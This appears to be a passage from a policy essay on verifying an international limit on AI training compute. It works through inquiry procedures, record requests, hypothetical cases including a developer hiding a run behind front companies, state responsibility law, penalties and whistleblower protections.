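Sixty days may be too long to wait if the suspected run is still going. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires a party that discovers a run over the limit to report it and halt it. That makes sense once the party knows what it has found, but in June A has only a suspicion. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, switching off Hazel's 100,000 chips for ten days would cost $48 million, mostly at the expense of customers who may have done nothing wrong. It would be cheaper to let the work continue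 but forbid anyone to release the resulting model, or use it in research, until the question is closed. If a run of forbidden size is still the most likely explanation after B's first answer, B should stop the run.

### What the company may contest

B's national authority writes to Hazel first, because Hazel owns the meters and knows its customers. Hazel should be able to object that a request goes beyond the question, or that the records need a stricter confidentiality marking. A judge with a security clearance could rule on these objections within 48 hours, while an independent custodian holds the records. Hazel should not be able to contest whether A had good reason to ask, because that is for the two governments to settle and litigation could expose A's sources.

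The company also needs a chance to correct mistakes before B answers, since one wrong figure could put a run on the wrong side of 10^26. B should show the company the factual part of the draft and allow a day for comments. The American chemical rules offer less, because the company comments after the inspectors have written down their findings. BIS sends it the inspectors' final report and considers its comments, as far as possible, when the government responds.

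The American rules are stricter about time for a challenge inspection, giving the owner four hours after receiving the notice to consent. If the owner does not consent, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The owner can call a lawyer in that time but can hardly decide which racks and screens to cover. BIS may offer a free advance team to help the site prepare, and an AI statute should guarantee one.

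### Records that cost the fewest secrets

B should ask for the least revealing record first and stop when it has an answer.

| Record | What it can settle | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings and maintenance records | When the extra chips were on | Almost nothing |
| Chip-hours by customer, with codes for names | Whether one customer could have reached 10^26 FLOP | The size of each account |
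| Volume of traffic between customers' chips | Whether several accounts were sharing one run | The rough layout of the clusters |
| A developer's sealed record of a run | What total the developer recorded at the time | The run's size and dates |
| Workload log entries for June | What the chips were doing | Research methods and future models |

The site's 100,000 chips provided 72 million chip-hours in June. A customer would have needed about 28 million of those to reach 10^26 FLOP at full speed, or about 14 million with 8-bit numbers. B can therefore use the customer records to rule out any customer that used fewer than 14 million chip-hours, as far as this site is concerned.

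If A still has doubts on day 15, the commissioners and their deputies meet with interpreters and two or three approved readers on each side. Hazel's site engineer can attend as a witness for one item, under the limits on company experts, and then leave. A developer that used the chips may also send a witness, but none of its competitors should be present.

A two-government commission would also need neutral people to establish the facts and to stop improper inspection requests. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Executive Council can have a group of experts examine the data and report the facts. It can also stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither government involved takes part in that decision. In an AI commission, the third-country examiner who investigates leaks could do both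 jobs, but would need technical staff, or at least a list of specialists to call on.

A visit should last no more than 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If B will not accept inspectors from A's government, it could admit the examiner's specialists and one observer from A. If B refuses the observer, the final report should record the refusal, as the Convention requires.

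### Three endings

Suppose first that the explanation is innocent. The network equipment arrived early, so Hazel switched on every chip and rented them to nine customers. The largest customer used 12 million chip-hours, which amounts to at most 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP even with 8-bit numbers. The customers are independent companies, and almost no data passed between one customer's chips and another's. B explains this on day 10, and A closes the question on day 15 without anyone opening a workload log. B's declaration was a forecast that turned out wrong, so the parties might add a duty to update such forecasts within two weeks.

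Suppose instead that the company made a mistake. One developer, Rowan, rented the whole site. It had sealed a record of a run of 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold for a public notice. When B opens the record, it turns out to cover only pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the same model took another 2.1 × 10^25, so the full total was 1.04 × 10^26. Rowan's engineers had misread the counting rule. B gives a late notice, corrects its declaration, has the model tested and checks Rowan's other runs for the same error. The commissioners could then sign a text like this:

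*The parties discussed a training run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP of which State B had not given notice. State B has now given notice, corrected its declaration and checked the developer's other runs. State A considers the question closed.*

Rowan's name would go in an annex for approved readers. The record should also describe how much access B gave, as final reports on challenge inspections must. A future commissioner may need to know whether the question was marked "closed" because A had seen the evidence or because A had given up asking for it.

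Now suppose that Rowan deceived its own government. The customer records show six apparently unrelated companies with 12 million chip-hours each, too few for any of them to have reached the threshold. B passes this on in good faith on day 10. The answer looks like the innocent one, except that it leaves out the traffic between customers. A asks for those figures, and they show that chips rented by all six companies exchanged data constantly, as they would in a single large run. At about the same time, a Rowan engineer reports that the six companies are fronts for Rowan. Investigators search Rowan's offices with a warrant and confirm that it trained one model with 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

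B has now unknowingly given A a false answer. It should correct the answer within 48 hours, even if prosecutors would rather keep their investigation quiet. It should also stop Rowan from using the model and require the test Rowan avoided. If B ordered Rowan to delete the weights, compliance would be hard to check, since Rowan could keep a copy. A one-year ban on selling the model would be much easier to enforce and would remove much of the commercial gain. On day 60 the commissioners record a breach and B's correction of it. The prosecution continues under B's law, and A receives a report on the outcome.

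### When a company's act counts as the state's

In the third ending, the treaty's wording determines whether B itself broke international law. Under the general rules in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is not responsible for a private company's conduct merely because the company is on its territory. The conduct counts as the state's if the company is exercising governmental authority granted by law or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

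The occupation of the American embassy in Tehran is the standard example of adoption. The International Court of Justice held that the militants' seizure of the embassy in November 1979 was not itself Iran's act, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The continuing occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it. If B discovered Rowan's secret model and gave it to the army instead of reporting it, A could argue that B had adopted the run.

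Iran's failure to protect the embassy shows that a state can also be responsible for its own conduct when private people do the damage. Many treaties require states "to ensure" that companies behave in a certain way. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion about companies that mine the deep seabed under a state's sponsorship, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "to ensure" is a duty of due diligence. The state must adopt suitable laws, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise the companies, and riskier activities require more care. The American Society of International Law describes this as an obligation of conduct rather than of result. A sponsoring state that has taken the necessary measures is not liable if its company still causes damage.

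Due diligence would be a poor standard for an AI agreement. If B had a good statute and competent inspectors, Rowan's hidden run would not put B in breach. A would also have to prove that B had been careless, using evidence about B's ministries that only B holds. A government that secretly encouraged Rowan could cite its statute as evidence of diligence. In the worked case, A can prove how much computing took place far more easily than it can prove what B's officials knew.

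Space law offers a better model. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) traces Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* to a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which the Soviet Union opposed any private activity in space. The treaty allows private activity but makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private bodies also need the state's authorisation and "continuing supervision". The International Institute of Space Law's *Responsibility in Space Law* reads this as attributing the acts of private bodies to the state.

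An AI agreement could say:

*Each party is responsible for every training run by a developer whose home state it is, as if the party had carried out the run itself. It must authorise and supervise runs above the threshold, correct any breach and report the correction. A party may not excuse a breach by citing its own law, a court's decision or a company's deception.*

The last sentence matters for the United States, where a judge might refuse a warrant. General international law already bars a state from using its own law as an excuse, but a government is less likely to be surprised by that rule if the agreement it signed states it.

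The consequences of a breach should depend on how the government behaves. Holding an honest government strictly responsible for a company that lied to it may seem harsh, and could tempt that government to hide what it found. If B finds and reports a breach itself, it should only have to correct it. If B waits for A to ask, it should also give A extra access to the company's later runs. A should be able to suspend its own duties only if B conceals a serious breach or refuses to correct it. The agreement would still record that B was in breach in all three situations, so Rowan's run can be put right without first deciding whether B was unlucky or dishonest.

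### Refusals and penalties

Suppose Hazel refuses to hand over its customer records. The U.S. chemical weapons act lets federal district courts order any action that the act or the treaty requires. An AI statute should copy this provision and require the court to decide within days. B's deadline for answering A should still apply while the court considers the case, since a company could otherwise suspend an international procedure by going to court.

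A refusal of entry is harder to overcome if the law requires probable cause. B could instead bring forward the site's annual inspection and ask for an administrative warrant, but Hazel would argue that officials had chosen the date because of the accusation. A 70-megawatt discrepancy between a declaration and a meter reading might well be enough for a criminal warrant, which would avoid that argument.

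Penalties against the company should follow a separate track, because a fair hearing takes longer than 60 days. BIS's *Enforcement* describes the procedure for chemical cases. The bureau may first send the company draft charges and invite it to discuss a settlement. Once the State Department issues formal charges, the company has 15 business days to request a hearing and another 30 days to answer. An administrative law judge decides on the balance of the evidence. The department then has 30 days to change the decision, and the company has 30 days to go to a federal appeals court. These time limits add up to about 111 days, not counting the hearing itself or the appeal.

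Two features of that procedure suit AI developers well. The judge can protect confidential business information during the case, and can treat the disputed facts as proved if a company disobeys an order to produce evidence. The commission should apply the same principle to a government. If B cannot account for the extra power because Hazel will not cooperate, the commission should record that B failed to answer the question, but not that a forbidden run took place, because a company may refuse in order to hide something else, such as smuggled chips.

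The chemical rules punish only wilful failures to report, so Rowan would pay nothing for misreading the counting rule. That is reasonable for a first mistake, since a company that expects a fine for every error will be slow to admit one. But the AI statute should impose a penalty if the company does not correct the mistake within ten days of learning of it. In setting a penalty, the judge considers culpability, earlier violations and whether the company had an internal compliance programme. Rowan's use of front companies would count heavily against it on culpability, and the executives who approved them should also risk prison.

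### Employees who report a breach

Without the engineer's report, investigators might have needed months to prove that Rowan controlled its six supposed rivals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do, alongside audits, software and hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for protected reporting channels and incentives to use them.

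If 50 employees know about a hidden run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten employees, the chance is 18%. A company planning to cheat would therefore tell as few people as possible, and automated research makes that easier because AI agents could do work that once needed a large team. Rewards could make each person more likely to report, but they would also attract false claims. The national authority should compare every report with meter and customer records before it acts.

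American law partly protects employees who report their company. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. Federal trade secrets law protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. Neither law was written for a treaty, and an engineer who went to a foreign government or a third-country examiner could lose the federal protection.

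The AI statute should make the national authority the normal place for employees to report, and should override any company secrecy agreement that forbids reporting. An employee should be able to describe a run and identify the relevant records, but should not copy weights or training code, which the authority does not need. If the company dismisses the employee within two years of the report, it should have to prove that the report was not the reason. Foreign nationals would also need protection from losing their visas when they lose their jobs.

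None of this helps if the government is part of the deception. Both parties could promise not to punish anyone who reports to the third-country examiner, but an engineer would be unwise to rely on that promise in a country where officials can later classify the report as a state secret. A therefore should not treat a lack of reports from people in B as evidence that B is complying.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

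A procedure can go wrong long before either side withdraws from it. Commissioners should watch for these signs:

- **Errors surface only after a foreign question.** A national authority that supervises its companies properly will find some mistakes itself. If B corrects its declarations only when A asks, B is probably not checking them.
- **Answers are punctual but explain nothing.** B may send large files on the tenth day, every time, without saying how they account for the discrepancy.
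- **The same question returns.** If A asks about Hazel's power use in June, September and December, the first record closed the question without resolving it.
- **Questions follow politics.** A burst of requests before a trade negotiation, or just before a rival's product launch, suggests that a government is using the commission for something else. After a challenge inspection, the chemical treaty's Executive Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to ask, and can consider making it bear some of the cost.
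- **Companies' objections set the pace.** One contested request is normal, but if most answers arrive late because of litigation, the statute needs shorter deadlines.
- **Nobody asks anything.** With hundreds of sites and imperfect declarations, a year without questions more likely means that the parties have stopped looking, or expect no useful answer.

In the first two decades of the chemical weapons treaty, no government requested a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. The three governments may have doubted that Syria would let inspectors see anything important. But a right that governments have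 never used is hard to use for the first time in a crisis, because nobody knows how the other side will react. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore each make at least one site visit a year, starting with sites that neither of them suspects.
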